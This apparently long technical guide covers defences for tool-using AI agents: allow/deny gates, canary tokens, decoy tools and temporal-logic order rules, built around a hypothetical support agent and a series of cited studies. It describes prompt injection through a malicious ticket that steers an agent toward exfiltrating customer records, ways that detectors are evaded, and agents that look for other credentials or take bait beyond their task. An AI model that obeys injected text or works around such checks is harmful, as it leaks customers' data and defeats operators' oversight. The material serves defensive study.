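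Text rules are still useful against ordinary mistakes. If a model uploads code out of habit, it will probably write the command in the usual way, and the rule will catch it. Text rules are less reliable against hidden instructions from an attacker, or against a model that tries another way to do the same thing after a denial. Those cases require controls on files and network traffic that operate below the tool call.

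Tools with separate, typed arguments avoid most of this trouble. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, which largely determine what happens. The support agent has no shell, so its rules are far easier to write than a coding agent's. It still sends free text in the search terms for `search_customers` and in the body of an email. The company can reduce the difficulty by giving `search_customers` separate fields for an email address and an order number.

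### How well checks on current state work

Reddy and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of rules that read current state. On airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, their four checks raised the success rate by 12.4 percentage points with gpt-4o-mini and 10.4 with GPT-5.2. They also examined whether each check had blocked the right calls, counting a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also omitted the call.

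| Check | What it blocks | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations ruled out by fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 | 161 |
| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent has not read in the session | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against policy | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

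Across all the checks, about 80% of the blocks were correct, but the baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42. Anyone running such checks should therefore count errors separately for each rule. The audit also covered a fifth check, which the researchers left out of the final set. Success rose by three percentage points when they removed the baggage check from these five.

Removing the cancellation check lowered success by two points, and removing any other check did no harm. Two points is small compared with the total gain of 12.4, though, and some of it may be chance. The check also blocked 161 calls without error, which is a better reason to credit it with most of the gain.

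The improvement came mainly in the 26 tasks where the checks blocked at least one call. In those tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be random variation. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26.0% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8.0%. With GPT-5.2, the checks blocked a call in 43 of 250 runs. Results got worse on three of the tasks where this happened, so rules chosen for one model may block too much for another.

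Two further experiments tested such checks in settings where they should make no difference. In the retail tasks, whose tools enforce the rules themselves, success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs when a gate was added, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the apparent loss came from a bug in the gate that blocked corrected requests the tools would have accepted. The other experiment used BFCL, a general benchmark of tool use in which bad calls usually return an error. A check that each requested tool existed never blocked anything in 200 test cases, and success was 51.0% with it and 52.5% without. A gate is therefore most useful in front of tools that accept requests they should refuse. Reddy and colleagues suggest putting the rule in the tool's own code if the operator controls it.

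They also acknowledge several limits:

- They wrote the checks from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so the gain on new tasks may differ.
- They did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped. It could not have helped where the user lied about the facts.
- Each denial told the agent why its call had failed, and that explanation may account for part of the improvement.
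- A check can enforce only rules that stored data can settle. "Refund if the customer was treated unfairly" is beyond it.

The gain also depends on the choice of tasks. It was 30 percentage points on eight tasks selected because they often provoked violations. An operator who tests a new rule only on the incidents that prompted it will probably overestimate its value in the same way.

### Hiding a tool or blocking its calls

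An operator can keep an agent from using a tool by removing it from the list the model receives or by blocking calls to it. In Claude Code, a deny rule that consists only of a tool's name removes the tool from the model's context. A deny rule that also includes a pattern leaves the tool visible and blocks the calls that match.

AWS's gateway combines the two methods. According to AWS, when an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that its policies would always deny. It can't check arguments at that point because no call exists yet. A refund tool with a $500 limit therefore stays on the list, and the gateway checks the amount when a call arrives.

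Hiding a blocked tool makes the model unlikely to call it, so the agent doesn't waste steps on calls that would fail. But the operator loses some information, because an attempt to call a blocked tool may be the first sign that something has misdirected the agent. The gate should also refuse calls to hidden tools, because if the operator withdraws a tool mid-session, its description may still be in the model's context.

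The set of hidden tools can also change from step to step. In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) examine a gate they had developed earlier, which shows the agent only the next tool it needs. Each tool has a "contract" that lists what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it needs. The gate uses these contracts to plan the most efficient sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal, then reveals the first one. A high-risk tool stays hidden unless the plan needs it and the required authorization is in place. If the task is to summarize a ticket, for example, the gate hides `send_email` because the plan doesn't need it.

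### Errors in tool descriptions

This kind of gate makes wrong decisions if the contracts are wrong. Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools, eight of them high-risk, and a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction. When a contract misstated both what a dangerous tool required and what it produced, the planner treated the tool as a shortcut, and the agent called it in every test. When only the risk level was wrong, the agent called the tool in 25% of tests, because the gate checks risk only after the planner has chosen a tool. An operator with limited time should therefore check the stated requirements and effects before the risk labels.

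Their remedy, ContractGuard, adds three checks:

1. It accepts a contract only if a trusted party has signed it.
2. It compares the contract with a trusted reference copy and restores any field that differs.
3. After the tool has run, it ignores any result that the contract did not declare, so that later decisions do not rely on it.

The researchers then tried all 256 combinations of alterations for each high-risk tool in their model. With only the first check, or the first two, some alteration still worked against seven of the eight tools, but with all three checks, no alteration worked against any of them. The result was the same for six commercial and open language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, as expected, because a model can't call a tool it never receives.

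This result depends on the reference copy being correct. If an attacker can change that copy, ContractGuard will restore the attacker's version. The third check also comes too late to prevent some harm, such as an email that the tool has already sent. The 100 tools exist only as entries in a model, so the experiment does not measure how often real descriptions are wrong or how much work it takes to keep reference copies up to date.

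Simpler gates have the same dependence. Docker's agent treats a tool as safe if its description marks it as read-only, and in `balanced` mode it runs the tool without asking. If a tool server's developer marks a tool as read-only by mistake, the user will not get a prompt. The support company can avoid relying on such marks by judging each tool's risk itself, keeping a copy of the descriptions it reviewed, and reviewing them again whenever a server changes one.

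### The rules for the support agent

The support company's gate uses default-deny and checks rules in the order deny, ask, allow. The agent program supplies the ticket number for the session, so the model can't choose a different one. In the table, "the customer" means the person whose account opened that ticket.

| Tool | Allow when | Where the gate looks | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | The ticket number is the one assigned to the session | Agent program | Deny |
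| `search_customers` | The call contains one complete email address or order number | Arguments | Deny |
| `verify_customer` | The account belongs to the customer | Ticket system | Deny |
| `read_file` | The file, after the gate has resolved any links, is in the support-policy folder | File system | Deny |
| `send_email` | Every recipient, including anyone copied in, is the customer's address on record, and there is no attachment | Ticket system, customer database | Deny |
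| `issue_refund` | The order belongs to the customer, and the amount is a positive number no greater than 100 euros or the sum still refundable | Order database | Ask if only the 100-euro limit fails; otherwise deny |
| Any other tool | Never | Tool name | Deny |

The refund rule doesn't check that `verify_customer` has already succeeded, which the company also wants. That check depends on the order of calls, so it needs a sequence gate.

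Suppose the agent now reads the malicious ticket and follows its hidden text. A request for all customer records fails because it contains no complete email address or order number. If the agent has obtained records in some other way and tries to email them to the outside address, the gate blocks the message because that address doesn't match the customer's. The gate does this without analysing the hidden text or the model's intentions.

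Before using the table, the company should test each rule with calls close to its limits. For `issue_refund`, these include a refund of exactly 100 euros, a refund of 100.01 euros, a call with no amount, a refund on someone else's order and a refund on an order already refunded in full. The company should also test each allow rule with ordinary calls that must succeed. Otherwise, it would not notice a rule like the airline's baggage check until customers complained.

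The table's rule for `send_email` checks where a message goes but not what it contains. If the person who opened the ticket is trying to steal records, the customer's address on record is the thief's own, so the gate will allow the email. The rule for `search_customers` makes this harder by limiting each search, but it doesn't limit the number of searches. A rule to block emails containing other customers' data would have to detect that data in free text, where names and addresses can appear in many forms.

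## Planting canary tokens and decoy tools

With a canary token, such as a fictitious customer in the company's database, the gate only has to search free text for one set of planted details instead of recognizing every customer's data. A match suggests an attack, but how strongly depends mostly on how often harmless sessions also produce one.

### From honeytokens to prompt canaries

Lance Spitzner described the idea in an essay on honeytokens published by Symantec (2003). A honeytoken is a digital item with no authorized use, such as a fake login or database entry. In his main example, a hospital adds a record for a patient called "John F. Kennedy". No real patient has that name, so an employee who opens the record is probably browsing out of curiosity. Spitzner noted that the practice was much older than the word, citing map makers who drew invented towns to catch competitors copying their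 maps. He also warned that an employee who touches a honeytoken may just be confused, so someone still has to investigate.

Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, applied the idea to stolen password files. Websites usually store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, but a thief can often recover the original by hashing many guesses. Their scheme stores 20 hashes for each user, one for the real password and 19 for decoys. If the decoys are as plausible as the real password, a thief who recovers all 20 and tries one has a 95% chance of setting off an alarm. A separate server holds only the position of the correct hash, so breaking into that server alone reveals no passwords. The operator can set the alarm to block the login or to let it proceed and silently notify an administrator.

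Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst, supplies ready-made traps. Its guide, which opens with *Introduction*, lists more than 30 types, including fake AWS keys, credit card numbers, database dumps and email addresses. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had one break-in that exposed secrets in five public code repositories and, by its own account, credits canary tokens and an attentive team with helping it detect the break-in earlier.

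*Rebuff* (Pienaar and Anver, 2023) is an open-source tool that applies canary tokens to language models. It adds a unique word to the prompt and checks whether the word appears in the model's answer. If it does, the user may have tricked the model into revealing its instructions, so Rebuff stores the user's input to help it recognize similar attacks. Pienaar and Anver described the tool as an early version that could raise false alarms and miss attacks. GitHub Next's *Canary* instead uses a set of constrained models to screen untrusted input before a more capable agent reads it.

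### Canaries for an agent

An agent can leak or misuse data through its tool calls as well as its answers, so a gate checks the calls for canaries. An operator can plant four kinds of canary.

| Canary | Where the operator plants it | What the gate looks for | How a harmless session could trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret string | System prompt | The string in a call's arguments | The agent quotes its instructions to explain a decision |
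| Fake credential | The model's context, or a file the agent can read | The credential in a call's arguments | The agent tries another password after a login error |
| Fake record | Customer database | The record's details in an outgoing message | A customer mistypes an order number and reaches the record |
| Decoy tool | The list of tools the model receives | A call to that tool | The agent picks the tool because its description seems to fit |

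Each canary should go in only one place, so that an alert identifies where the data came from. Thinkst gives this advice for the tokens in Canary, its commercial product. If the canary is a secret string, the agent program can generate a new one for every session. The gate needs a list of all the canaries, and the agent must not be able to read it. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* also suggests fake entries for MCP servers. These would mainly catch an intruder who reads the settings on a compromised machine, rather than a misdirected agent.

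**Matching.** Before a call runs, the gate compares the tool's name with its decoys and searches every argument field for the planted strings. It should first remove differences in spacing, punctuation and capitalization. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested a system that combines decoy tools, fake credentials and a list of approved argument values. In one set of tests, seven attacks evaded the system. Each exploited either a comparison that failed when a model added spaces to an account number or a field that the system did not check.

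The search should cover outgoing calls, because the evidence comes from the agent trying to send or use a canary. A canary's presence in the model's context is not a warning by itself, since the secret string is there in every session and the agent may retrieve the fake record by accident. Searching the calls adds little delay. Rassul and Rashid report that their three checks together added less than 50 milliseconds per call.

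**The alert.** An alert should include the canary, the session, the call's arguments and the calls that preceded it, so that a person can judge what happened. The gate can also block the call, since it has not run yet. A silent alarm of the kind Juels and Rivest describe would let the call run, even if it emailed out stolen records, so it suits only harmless calls, such as calls to a decoy tool. Operators can decide separately whether an alert should also restrict the rest of the session and what to tell the agent about it.

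### Fake credentials in the model's context

A fake credential works best if the model can't reach any real ones. Chauhan and Revankar (2026) built a prototype on this principle in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*. The program that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and the model's context contains only canaries in the same format. A simple statistical model of real credentials generates the canaries, so they don't stand out by their length, prefix or mix of characters.

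Suppose the context contains *k* canaries and *m* real credentials, and an attacker obtains one of them at random. If the detector misses a leaked canary with probability *β*, the chance of detection is:

P(detect) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

With four canaries, one real credential and a 1% miss rate, the chance is about 79%. If the real credential moves out of the context, *m* is zero and the chance rises to 99%. The calculation assumes that the attacker can't tell canaries from real credentials. If a label or nearby text reveals which credential works, the attacker can choose that one and the canaries are useless.

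The prototype combines canaries with two other monitors. One examines the model's internal activations for signs that it is about to reveal a credential, but most commercial providers do not offer access to these activations. The other continuously estimates how much secret information has leaked during a conversation. Chauhan and Revankar tested several configurations on attacks from public benchmarks and measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts.

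| Configuration | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Canary matching in the model's text | 30% | 0% |
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Prototype without the activation monitor | 71% | 0.8% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

In a separate small test, the detector recognized 99% of leaked canaries, so most of the attacks that canary matching missed in the table probably never put a recognizable canary in the output. Canary matching did even worse in 50 synthetic conversations where an attacker extracted information a little at a time. It caught 6% of these attacks, while the running estimate caught 90%. Chauhan and Revankar call these results preliminary because they wrote the conversations themselves.

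None of these figures applies directly to a tool-call gate, because the prototype checks the text the model writes and the study excludes credentials passed in structured tool-call arguments. Chauhan and Revankar call this exclusion a severe blind spot, because many agents use credentials mainly in such arguments. They recommend running the same checks on the arguments before each call goes out, but did not test this.

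AgentShield does search tool-call arguments for five fake credentials, but these never triggered in its standard tests because the simulated agents worked through tools and had no reason to open the files containing them. A canary in a place the agent never visits adds little overhead but is unlikely to detect much. The fake credentials did trigger when Rassul and Rashid ran attacks aimed specifically at stealing credentials.

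*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) provides clearer evidence about placement. Small language models acted as attackers trying to export records from a mock database service. In the first experiment, a debugging page leaked the real access key, and the decoys were elsewhere on the service. The model read the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. This experiment had only one session for each type of decoy. Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the model had found the key and ran a larger test.

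That test compared three versions of the service in 20 sessions each. When the debugging page leaked the real key, the model exported the records every time. When the operator removed the page, it never did. When the page contained a canary key instead, the model never exported the records either. It used the canary in 19 sessions, and the service cut it off each time. Removing the leak therefore accounted for all the measurable prevention, and the canary added detection. The model received the addresses of the relevant pages in advance, so the result does not show how often an attacker would find the bait unaided.

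### Decoy tools and the claim of 100% precision

The gate only has to recognize a decoy tool's name, so it needs no string matching. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes such a detector in prompt-shield, an open-source library for detecting prompt injection. The detector has five default decoys: `admin_shell`, `internal_debug_console`, `system_key_dump`, `sudo_execute_raw` and `priv_esc_helper`. An operator can list them as tools that do nothing, or choose other names.

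The detector reports an attack with a confidence of 1.0 if the agent calls a decoy, and with a confidence of 0.95 if the incoming text only mentions a decoy's name. The second check can easily raise false alarms. For example, a customer who pastes an error log containing `admin_shell` into a ticket would trigger it, even if the agent did nothing unusual.

Munirathinam argues that no legitimate request leads to decoy tools, and so claims "one hundred percent precision" for actual calls to them, meaning that every alert is a real attack. The only tests of the detector are 20 unit tests, which check that the code recognizes decoy names in the formats that different agent frameworks use. These tests do not measure how often an agent calls a decoy when nobody is attacking it, and Munirathinam left the detector out of the study's benchmark experiments.

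The argument also assumes that an agent calls only the tools its task requires, which is not always true. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt, but it opened the debugging page, used the canary key it found there instead, and lost its access. Anthropic's incident log describes a coding agent that searched for other credentials after a login error, and that agent could have triggered a fake credential in the same way. An agent that can't complete a task might also try a tool called `internal_debug_console` to find out why.

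An operator might still want to know about such a call, since the agent has gone beyond its task. But no attacker caused it, so treating the alert as a sign of an attack could lead to the wrong response, such as closing the customer's account.

Rassul and Rashid reduce the risk by giving their decoys names that even a confused agent should not find useful, such as `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`. They ran 97 harmless tasks five times each with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, and none of the 485 runs raised an alarm. This is better evidence than unit tests, but it covers only one model and a limited set of tasks.

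AgentShield's detection figures are harder to interpret. It caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. But elsewhere Rassul and Rashid report no successful attacks on GPT-5-mini in 512 undefended runs, so the two counts appear to use different definitions of success. The decoy tools contributed less than the approved-value list. Across four models with 512 attack runs each, the decoys fired between 0 and 59 times per model, and the list between 105 and 127 times. In a further set of attacks, some of the injected instructions told the agent to run a decoy by name, which makes detection easier than against an attacker who did not know the names.

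### How reliable an alert is

The share of alerts that are real depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the canary. Let *p* be the share of sessions that are compromised, *s* the share of compromised sessions in which the canary fires, and *f* the share of harmless sessions in which it fires. Then:

P(compromised | alert) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is compromised and the canary fires in half of those. In a million sessions, 100 are compromised and the canary catches 50. The number of false alerts depends on *f*.

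| Harmless sessions that trigger the canary | Real alerts per million sessions | False alerts per million sessions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |

If the support company runs 1,000 sessions a day, it gets a real alert about every 20 days with either canary. The quieter canary also produces a false alert about every 100 days. The noisier one produces a false alert every day, so the staff may stop investigating before a real alert arrives.

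Even if the noisier canary fired in every compromised session, only 9% of its alerts would be real. The operator would gain more by finding out which harmless tasks trigger it and moving or renaming it than by trying to catch more attacks with it.

An ordinary benchmark can hide this problem because it contains a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. If half of the test sessions were compromised, 99.8% of the noisier canary's alerts would be correct, compared with 5% in the company's daily work.

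Small tests of harmless sessions can't show that the false alarm rate is low enough either. Rassul and Rashid calculate that, with zero false alarms in 485 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.79%, using a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, fewer than 1% of alerts in this example would be real. A company would need about 300,000 harmless sessions without an alert to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Few companies can run such a test in advance, but they can collect the data by logging alerts without acting on them automatically at first.

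### Canaries that are hard to recognize or remove

A canary has to be plausible to whoever might steal it. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) generates fake credentials that contain an organization's own domain, service names and naming conventions. On a believability scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.778, compared with 0.576 for credentials made from generic templates. The comparison used 32 credentials of each type.

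Fixed rules produce all the scores, including the one labelled "human acceptance", for which no person examined a credential. The rules reward the organization's names and penalize generic strings such as "example.com". PHANTOM inserts those names and avoids those strings, so it was bound to score well. The experiment does not show whether a human thief or a language model would be more likely to try to use PHANTOM's credentials.

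Realism also raises the rate of harmless triggers when the agent itself might take the bait, because an agent trying to get past an error is more likely to try a spare password that looks convincing. AgentShield's decoy tools have blatant names, but misdirected models still called them. In tests with attackers who knew about the defence, the four models called the decoys 87 times, even though some of the injected text warned that a decoy was a trap. An obvious decoy may therefore be better for an operator who is mainly worried about hidden instructions. A fake customer record still needs to look real, because it should leave the database along with the others.

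*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes marking whole documents with an identifier that readers can't see. The identifier is encoded in the spacing, in invisible characters, in look-alike letters, or in the word choices of a generated text. An AI provider would then check each uploaded document for an identifier before its model reads the text. This could reveal that malware or an employee had sent a company's confidential files to the provider, but only if the provider agreed to run the check.

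Every identifier survived ordinary copying and clean-up. A combination of generated text and hidden characters survived deliberate attempts at removal 97% of the time, but a badly chosen combination reduced that to zero because the methods interfered with each other. A support company could run the same check on its outgoing email. The check would detect a passage copied from a marked file but probably miss a summary, because the model would write new sentences without the marks. The cryptographic check produced no false matches, but a match shows only which document the text came from, not whether an employee or agent had a good reason to send it.

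### Canaries for the support agent

The support company adds a fake customer with an unusual name, an address and several orders. Its email address belongs to the company, which gives it to nobody. Mail to that address would be a further sign of a leak, even if the data left by a route the gate does not control. The company also excludes the record from newsletters, sales reports and any other job that processes all customers, since each could trigger an alert.

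The gate handles the record in two ways:

- If `search_customers` returns the fake customer, the gate makes a log entry.
- If the customer's name, address or order numbers appear in a `send_email` call, the gate blocks the email and raises an alert.

The company's rules allow only searches for one complete email address or order number. An attacker who wanted many records would have to make the agent try one order number after another. If 1 order in 100 is fake, the chance of finding at least one fake order after *n* searches that each match an order is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is about 10% after 10 searches, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

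A customer who mistypes an order number can also reach the fake record. If such typos reach somebody else's order in 1 session in 500, they reach a fake one in 1 session in 50,000. That is already twice the rate of the quieter canary in the earlier example, so a single search produces only a log entry.

The company also adds a decoy tool, `export_customer_table`, described as exporting every customer's details. Its code cannot read the database. The default rule already blocks calls to unlisted tools, but the decoy needs its own rule that denies the call and raises an alert. The decoy must also stay on the list of tools that the model receives, and some gateways, including AWS's, hide tools that their policies always deny.

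The decoy's name is a compromise, since an agent asked by a manager to list all customers with late parcels might reasonably try the tool. The company accepts this risk because its agent answers individual tickets and takes no requests from managers. An agent with broader duties would need a decoy whose name sounds less useful.

If the agent follows the hidden text in the malicious ticket, it may call the decoy tool `export_customer_table` to collect the records. That call raises an alert before the agent has read any customer's data. If the agent searches for records individually instead, the company has to rely on the fake customer and on the rule that restricts who can receive an email.

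The company should test each canary by triggering it after every change to the gate or the database, because the absence of alerts could mean that the canary is broken or that there were no attacks.

### Attacks that never touch a canary

A canary can't detect an attack that doesn't touch it. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, the model had no need to explore the decoys because it had already found a working key. An attacker who wants one particular customer's details from the support agent needs only one search, which will not return the fake record. If the agent then describes that customer in an email without copying anything planted, the gate finds no match.

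Canaries also work poorly against harmful calls that don't steal data. A ticket might lead the agent to pay a refund before checking who is asking. The order is real, the customer exists and the agent uses `issue_refund` every day, so the call would trigger no canary.

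## Writing rules about the order of calls

If the support agent pays a refund before `verify_customer` has succeeded, the refund can still satisfy every rule in the company's table. Only a gate that records earlier calls can detect the mistake.

### Four kinds of order rule

| Kind of rule | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|
| A must come before B | Pay no refund until the same customer has passed verification |
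| No B after A | Send no email outside the company after reading a confidential file |
| At most *n* calls | Pay at most one refund per order |
| No ending before C | Do not end the session until the customer has an answer |

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) wrote four short sequences of calls that each broke an order rule, although every call was acceptable on its own. Their gate caught all four sequences, while a gate that examines one call at a time would allow them.

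A rule of the first kind has to specify exactly what must come first. If the refund rule only requires an earlier call to `verify_customer`, a failed verification will unlock the refund. If it doesn't require both calls to be for the same customer, verifying one person will unlock refunds for everyone.

The later call may also have to use what the earlier one returned. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) examined a patient-intake benchmark in which an agent looks up details such as a patient's insurance status and then uses them to register the patient. The small open model Qwen3 often made the calls in the right order but ignored what the lookups returned. In 68% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful, the registration did not match the lookups.

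An operator who limits the number of calls has to decide what the limit applies to. If the refund count restarts with each session, a customer who opens a second ticket could receive a second refund for the same order. In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a rule can therefore be limited to past events that share a customer, a conversation or a resource such as an order, and it can also have a time window.

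### Two rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The past-time version suits a gate because its operators refer only to the current event and earlier ones. An event here is one tool call, together with its result once the tool has returned. The refund rule is:

G (refund(*c*) → O verified(*c*))

- refund(*c*) is true of a call to `issue_refund` for an order that belongs to customer *c*.
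- verified(*c*) is true of a call to `verify_customer` for customer *c* that returned success.
- → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true".
- O, for "once", means that what follows is true now or was true at some earlier event.
- G, for "globally", means that what follows must be true at every event.

In words, whenever the agent pays a refund to a customer, that customer must already have passed verification. The email rule is:

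G (external → ¬O confidential)

Here *external* is true of a `send_email` call with a recipient outside the company, *confidential* is true of a `read_file` call on a confidential file, and ¬ means "not". Under this rule, the agent must not send an external email after reading a confidential file in the same session.

The gate evaluates the part inside the brackets for each proposed call and denies the call if the result is false. The policy language in LeanGuard, the gate that Sankar and colleagues built, has ONCE and two other past-time operators. PREVIOUS refers to the event just before the current one. SINCE is true if a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. With SINCE, the company could accept a verification only if the customer's email address hasn't changed since.

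The operator also has to decide when an event counts. A verification should count only after the tool has reported success, so if the model requests `verify_customer` and `issue_refund` in the same reply, the refund has to wait. Events that remove a permission should count earlier, as soon as the gate lets the call through, because the result might arrive late or never. LeanGuard does this for actions that an agent may take only once, and *Agenra* does it for approvals.

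### The email rule as an automaton

An automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. The email rule needs only two states, because the gate has to record whether the agent has read a confidential file and nothing else.

```
                    read a confidential file
    +----------+                               +----------+
    |  UNREAD  | ----------------------------> |   READ   |
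    +----------+                               +----------+
    any other call:                            external email: deny
    allow, stay here                           any other call: allow

(no way back to UNREAD)
```

Suppose the support-policy folder contains a confidential guide to spotting refund fraud. The company's allow rule lets the agent email only the customer, so every email it sends is external. A session might then go as follows.

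| Proposed call | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | UNREAD | Allow | UNREAD |
| `send_email`, to acknowledge the ticket | UNREAD | Allow | UNREAD |
| `read_file`, to open the fraud guide | UNREAD | Allow | READ |
| `verify_customer` | READ | Allow | READ |
| `issue_refund` | READ | Allow | READ |
| `send_email`, to confirm the refund | READ | Deny | READ |

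The gate denies the last email even if it contains nothing from the guide, because the automaton records only that the agent opened the file. A person would then have to send the confirmation. A gate that tracks where data came from can be more precise, as a later section explains.

The refund rule needs a separate automaton for each customer, since verifying one customer must not unlock refunds for another. A limit on the number of calls would need a state for every possible count, so Xiao and colleagues keep counters outside the automaton and compare them with the limit at each call. This kind of gate does not have to reread the history, so its time per call does not grow with the length of the session.

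### What a gate can enforce by stopping calls

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it sees only what a program has done so far and can only stop it. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing the program does later can undo the violation.

Both rules above qualify. Once the agent has paid a refund without verification, nothing it does later will make the run compliant, so the gate has a definite moment to act. If a rule has no such moment, a monitor can't determine whether to step in, because at every point in a bad run some acceptable continuation still exists. Stopping the run may cut off one that would have turned out well, while waiting may let a bad run continue to the end.

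The rule "the ticket is eventually closed" is never definitely broken while the run continues. Suppose a ticket counts as closed when the customer has received an answer. Even after five hundred calls without an answer, the next call might still send one. Stopping the run would not help, because it would leave the ticket open for good.

The gate can approximate the rule by controlling how a session ends. Anand and colleagues treat ending the task as a call named `done`, and their gate, MENTOR, refuses it while required work remains. For the support agent, the rule becomes:

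G (done → O answered)

This is a safety property, because ending the session without an answer breaks it at once. The agent program would have to treat any reply without a tool call as a request for `done`. The gate still can't make the model write an answer. The agent could use up its calls, or the program could crash. In MENTOR's main experiments, agents had a limit of 40 calls, and MENTOR stopped refusing `done` after 25. A company that needs every ticket dealt with should also have ordinary code that passes unanswered tickets to a person.

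The new rule can also trap the agent when combined with the email rule. If the agent opens the fraud guide before answering the customer, it can no longer send the answer, and without an answer it can't end the session. Xiao and colleagues check a set of rules for conflicts in advance, but their method detects rules that can never all be satisfied together, and the agent can satisfy these two by answering first and reading the guide afterwards. MENTOR blocks any call that would make a later violation unavoidable, so it would block opening the guide until the agent had answered. The company could also add an exception to the new rule that lets a session end after a handover to a person.

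### Four systems and when they act

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces order rules while the model is still producing a call. LeanGuard and ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues) enforce them after the model has finished producing the call. MENTOR can do either.

| System | When it acts | Who wrote the rules for its experiments |
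|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | While the model generates a call | The researchers |
| MENTOR | While the model generates a call, or before the tool runs | Language models |
| ContrAgent | Before the tool runs | A language model, with human inspection |
| LeanGuard | Before the tool runs | A language model, with corrections by hand |

### Steering the model as it writes a call

Agent-C's rules use words such as `Before` and `After` along with conditions on arguments, results and stored data. It enforces them as follows.

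1. The model generates a tool name and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the history and passes both to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver checks whether any continuation of the session could still satisfy every rule.
3. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another. After a set number of failures, the agent receives an error message instead.

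With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and continue from there. Providers of closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. There it works much like an ordinary gate that automatically asks for another attempt.

In one simulated shop task, a customer called Sofia Li asked to return a camera. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a judge model, looked up her order and told her the details without checking who she was. The Agent-C rule requires an earlier, successful lookup of the customer who owns the order, so the agent had to identify her first.

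Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Agent-C raised conformance to the policy from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. Open models averaged 37.8% conformance without a guard, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.3% with a rule-based system called AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C. They also wrote 17 tasks for each domain in which a user tries to get the agent to do something forbidden, and Agent-C prevented the harmful calls in all of them.

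The perfect scores follow from the design, since Agent-C blocks every call that breaks the encoded rules. Its effect on task completion was harder to predict. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2%, and GPT-5's rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, which counted a task as complete only if the agent had also followed the policy.

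MENTOR can also intervene during generation by setting the probability of forbidden tool names to zero and raising the probability of calls that advance the task. Whether this works better than written advice depends on the model. In one domain, Llama 3.1 completed 42% of tasks in all five attempts when MENTOR altered its probabilities, but only 9% when it received written advice. Qwen3 completed 37% with altered probabilities and 77% with written advice. Anand and colleagues found written advice most effective for stronger agents, which can act on it.

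### Checking the complete call

A ContrAgent rule is a contract that pairs a guarantee about what the agent must do with an assumption about its surroundings that must hold for the guarantee to apply. A refund contract might assume that the policy service supplies valid authorization data and guarantee that refunds stay within the authorized amount. If the service sends bad data, ContrAgent reports the service as at fault, not the agent. ContrAgent compiles both parts into automata, which can check calls live or by replaying a recorded session.

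Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each area. The procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others.

| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
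| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Putting the procedure in the agent's prompt and using a judge model both stopped most forbidden tasks but also many permitted ones. The prompt did worst with long procedures. With ten or more constraints, the agent completed 18% of permitted tasks using the prompt and 100% using ContrAgent.

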